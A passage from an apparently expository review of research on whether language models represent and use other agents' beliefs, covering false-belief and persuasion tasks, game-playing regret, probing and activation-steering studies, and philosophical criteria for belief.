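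Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. An answered question from a related story also improved its predictions, but its score on whether actions were reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. That drop is hard to explain if the example simply got the model to use an understanding it already had.

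### Making someone believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the test around. They gave a model a goal, such as making Liam believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model couldn't talk to Liam, but it could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. It might let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him away and then move it. Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into a story with ordinary questions about who believed what. These are the results for goals that involved false beliefs:

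| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of the models were much better at answering questions than at acting. GPT-5 was equally good at both, and it was the only model to do better than the forty people who took the test. Its result is some of the best evidence that models can use information about beliefs. GPT-5 had to arrange what each character saw and keep track of several goals at once, so repeating the answer to a well-known story wouldn't have helped.

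Still, a model can achieve many of these goals using only the rule that people expect things to be where they last saw them. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's when the same goals were set in different places or events, such as a hospital or a wedding. And its answers were a surprisingly poor guide to its actions. It achieved 82% of the goals for which it had answered every question correctly, and 73% of the others.

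### Playing against someone who always picks rock

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, which is how much worse a player does than the best possible player would against the same partner:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

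Suppose your opponent in rock-paper-scissors picks rock a hundred times in a row. If a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, always picking paper gives you 100 points. Picking at random gives you about 0, so your regret, the average number of points per round by which you fall short of the best play, is about 1. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 92% of the moves of opponents like this, but its regret was 0.86. If it had always played the move that beat its own prediction, its regret would have been 0.12. Mixtral, another open model, showed a similar gap between prediction and play in a game where the players need to coordinate.

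Calling this a lack of theory of mind may be misleading. Riemer and colleagues also told Llama-3 70B what its opponent was about to play, and it still did worse than a simple program that had to learn from experience. A player who already knows the opponent's move doesn't need mindreading to win, so at least part of the problem must have another cause. By contrast, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1 played almost perfectly against single-move opponents in rock-paper-scissors, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 64% of their moves.

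By 2026, the best models did much better at such games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 251 people. GPT-5 outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents that reasoned at different depths. In another game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher when it had to predict first, but its predictions were worse than chance, so the benefit can't have come from accurate predictions alone.

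The opponents in these games were computer programs that based their moves on the player's earlier ones. A model could beat them by learning how their moves depended on its own, without attributing beliefs to them. A better test would give the opponent false information about the rules or the score and let the model see this. The model would then have to predict a mistake that the opponent had not made before.

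## Can internal evidence show that an AI system represents beliefs?

Psychologists have to infer what goes on inside an infant or a raven from what it does. If a language model's developers have released it, researchers can record every number the model computes while it reads a story, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. This could help with the logical problem, because a model that goes straight from a cue such as "Adu is out" to an answer about where he will look should have nothing in between that represents what he believes.

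A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model's answer depends on the activations at the last token.

### Oat milk or almond milk?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes on Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable settings. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other, and a statement about the pitcher follows.

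| Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it if she saw the swap? | Does she believe it if she missed the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No | Yes |

For each attention head, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to judge whether the statement was true and another to judge whether the character believed it. The second probe calculates

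P(Noor believes it) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations from that head, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ turns the total into a probability. On stories held back from training, the best probe for truth was right 97.8% of the time and the best probe for the character's belief 78.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief.

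The activations might record separately whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, without combining them into what she believes. A probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it could then get at most three of the table's four cases right, or 75%. Probes on the best heads scored slightly but significantly above 75%, so Mistral seems to have done some of the combining itself.

A probe may also find something that merely coincides with what researchers are looking for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes probes meant to read a model's own beliefs. They were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that finding information in a model doesn't establish that the model uses it to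 produce its answer.

### Pushing the activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers need to intervene by changing its activations and observing its answer. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of selected heads in a chosen direction, then asked the model to choose between two answers about what the character believed. One direction came from the probe for the character's belief. Another, which pointed towards statements that the character wrongly believes, came from a probe that sorted statements into the table's four cases.

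| Model and direction of the push | Correct when the character missed the change | Correct when the character saw it | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no push | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, "the character believes this" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B, "the character wrongly believes this" | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 47% | 73% | 37% |
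| DeepSeek-7B, "the character wrongly believes this" | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Mistral improved a good deal. DeepSeek hardly got better at telling the two versions apart, and mostly answered more often that people are mistaken.

It is also unclear what the successful push changed. In these stories, the character wrongly believes a statement whenever it is false and concerns a change she missed. A probe can identify such statements from those two facts alone, so the push may have strengthened those cues without changing any belief the model attributes to her. Pushing along the direction that represented only the character's belief had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues think this may be because the model's representation of reality outweighed it.

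The successful direction also helped on other tasks, raising Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% at predicting what a mistaken character would do and from 22% to 38% at inferring a mistaken belief from an action, though both scores are still worse than guessing. General knowledge scores stayed the same, so the model didn't simply get better at everything. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies the same method to models that also take in pictures, and again finds heads from which a probe can read a character's belief.

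### How a model finds the beer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps by which a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, answers a question about belief. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person has no belief about it. It was right 95% of the time, and 92% when the story also mentioned who could see whom. The steps seem to be these:

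1. The model marks Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first container and beer as the first drink.
2. It stores these marks together at the word "beer".
3. When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, it looks back for the matching marks and retrieves "first drink".
4. It looks back again to find out which drink that was, and answers "beer".

To test this, Prakash and colleagues took 80 pairs of stories and copied activations from one story in each pair to the other. Suppose the answer to one story is coffee, the second drink it mentions, and the answer to the other is tea, the first drink it mentions. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from a late layer of the tea story into the coffee story, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from a somewhat earlier layer, it answered "beer", which is the first drink in the coffee story but the wrong answer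 to both. This is expected if the earlier layer holds "first drink" and the model has not yet looked up which drink that is, whereas a memorised answer would not produce this pattern.

The model uses a separate mechanism to track whether one character can see another. When the researchers copied the activations from a sentence saying that one character can observe another into a story where he can't, the model named the drink instead of answering "unknown". They found the same steps in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost six times the size of the main model.

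These interventions show that the model uses the marks, but no character in the main stories has a false belief; each either knows what is in a container or has no idea. The instructions also stated that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe, so the model didn't have to supply that rule. With false-belief stories like Noor's, Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar steps, but the marks were in a different part of the model's activations. An intervention can therefore identify a variable that works for only one kind of story. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models consistently handled who could see whom.

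### What would count as a belief variable?

If a model represents what Adu believes about the flower, it should form the same internal state whether he saw Lin move it or a friend phoned to tell him. Changing that state should change the model's predictions of where he will look, what he will say and whether he will be surprised. Researchers should also be able to change that state without changing the model's answer about where the flower really is.

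Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested part of this on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their items state a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue." In others the model has to infer a belief, as when Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The researchers found a small part of the activations that controls the answer about a stated belief. When they replaced it with the same part from an item about a red cup, the model's answer changed from "blue" to "red". In models without extra training to follow instructions, the part for stated beliefs also controlled answers about inferred beliefs, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of the usual effect.

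So two kinds of evidence lead to much the same state. But that state controlled answers about the cup's real colour almost as strongly as answers about the believed colour. The state holds a colour, and a separate part of the activations selects whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the part that selects beliefs cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the part that selects reality cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2%. Each removal hardly affected the other kind of answer. These models therefore keep beliefs separate from facts and depend on that separation to answer.

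The study also shows that a probe can identify the wrong location. In one model, a probe on the colour words classified them with perfect accuracy as coming from a clause about belief or a clause about reality, but the state that controlled answers there did not separate the two.

Steele and colleagues add that the model re-reads a value from the text when a question calls for it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. This might help explain the gap between models' answers about what Mary knew about the mouldy crisps and their predictions of what she would do. That gap appeared in different and mostly larger models, so the link is only a guess.

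There is less evidence that one state drives many kinds of response, because Steele and colleagues asked about an object's colour or material, not about what anyone would do. An experiment in their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), gives a reason for caution. Models read that an object should go to Anna or Ben depending on its colour. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the state behind the reported colour changed the report every time, but never changed the model's answer about who should get the object. In another small model, it changed that answer about half the time. The experiment didn't involve beliefs, but a model could similarly use one state to report what Carol thinks and another to predict what she will do.

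### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Even a state that meets all these requirements might not be specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues compared stories about beliefs, in which a food truck moves after Alice has driven away, with stories about photographs, in which the truck moves after a photographer has taken its picture. They also used Python code in which a variable is either a separate copy of a list or another name for the same list. If the list changes, only the copy keeps the old value.

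In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads responded to an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and an outdated copy in Python. The researchers pushed 22 of these heads in directions calculated from each kind of item. On questions about beliefs, the photograph direction shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits, the units in which a model scores possible next words. The belief direction shifted it by 20.9 and the Python direction by 15.6. The belief direction transferred less well to questions about photographs, where it had 68% of the photograph direction's effect. Steele and colleagues similarly found in their companion paper that a part of the activations that selects one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, also largely controls answers about beliefs, paintings and the past.

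This is the best internal evidence for the sceptical view that models pass false-belief tests without any special understanding of minds. In human brain imaging, by contrast, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues accept that they may have missed belief-specific mechanisms in the models.

But a model could use general mechanisms to attribute beliefs. An outdated belief and an outdated photograph both show the world as it was, so it makes sense to handle them partly alike. They differ in that Alice's belief, together with her desire for tacos, leads her to the truck's old location, while a photograph alone doesn't lead anyone anywhere. A more informative test would change what Alice wants and check whether the model combines the same belief state with the new desire. Researchers would also need to show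 that changing Alice's belief doesn't change Bob's, which Sahin and colleagues have left for later work.

### Does a model need an internal state at all?

Bennett would credit an animal with beliefs about beliefs only if they made its predictions much simpler to reach. In a model, researchers can check for this simplification directly by testing whether many cues pass through one internal state. Povinelli and Vonk's reply would still apply, because that state could stand for something else, such as what Carol last saw clearly. Statements such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" are some evidence against this alternative, since they set the state without anyone having to see anything. However, the model can answer questions about these statements by repeating the colour.

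Buckner's argument about figs suggests a harder test, in which a familiar cue no longer goes with the usual belief. For example, Carol could watch Ben paint the cup red but be unable to tell red from green. An internal state that represents her belief should then differ from one that records what was in front of her.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as one of a model's own beliefs, and treat each as a matter of degree:

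- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** It stays consistent when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences.
- **Uniformity.** It works the same way for every subject.
- **Use.** It helps determine what the model does.

For attributed beliefs, accuracy would have to mean matching what the character should believe, even when that belief is false. The interventions provide evidence of use. Uniformity is more doubtful, since the marks in Llama-3-70B were in different places for different kinds of story. Coherence is also more doubtful, because Steele and colleagues cite work by Matteo Bortoletto and others in which representations of belief were sensitive to changes in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same work found that these representations were more reliable in larger models and in models trained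 to follow instructions.

On Dennett's 1981 view, internal evidence is unnecessary, because what matters is how well the intentional stance predicts the model's behaviour. The main evidence then comes from tests in stories and games, and a model that fails these tests whenever a container is transparent falls short of this standard, however good its probe results are.

Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. They examine models' internals partly because, in 2024, language models did little except produce text and didn't plan far ahead. That reason is weaker now that GPT-5 can arrange a series of events to give a character a false belief. But even on Dennett's view, it helps to know how a model gets its answers, because a model whose method works only for one kind of story will behave less predictably in others. Outside researchers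 can't easily find this out for the leading commercial models, so Steele and colleagues had to test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 by asking them questions, as Wimmer and Perner did with children.
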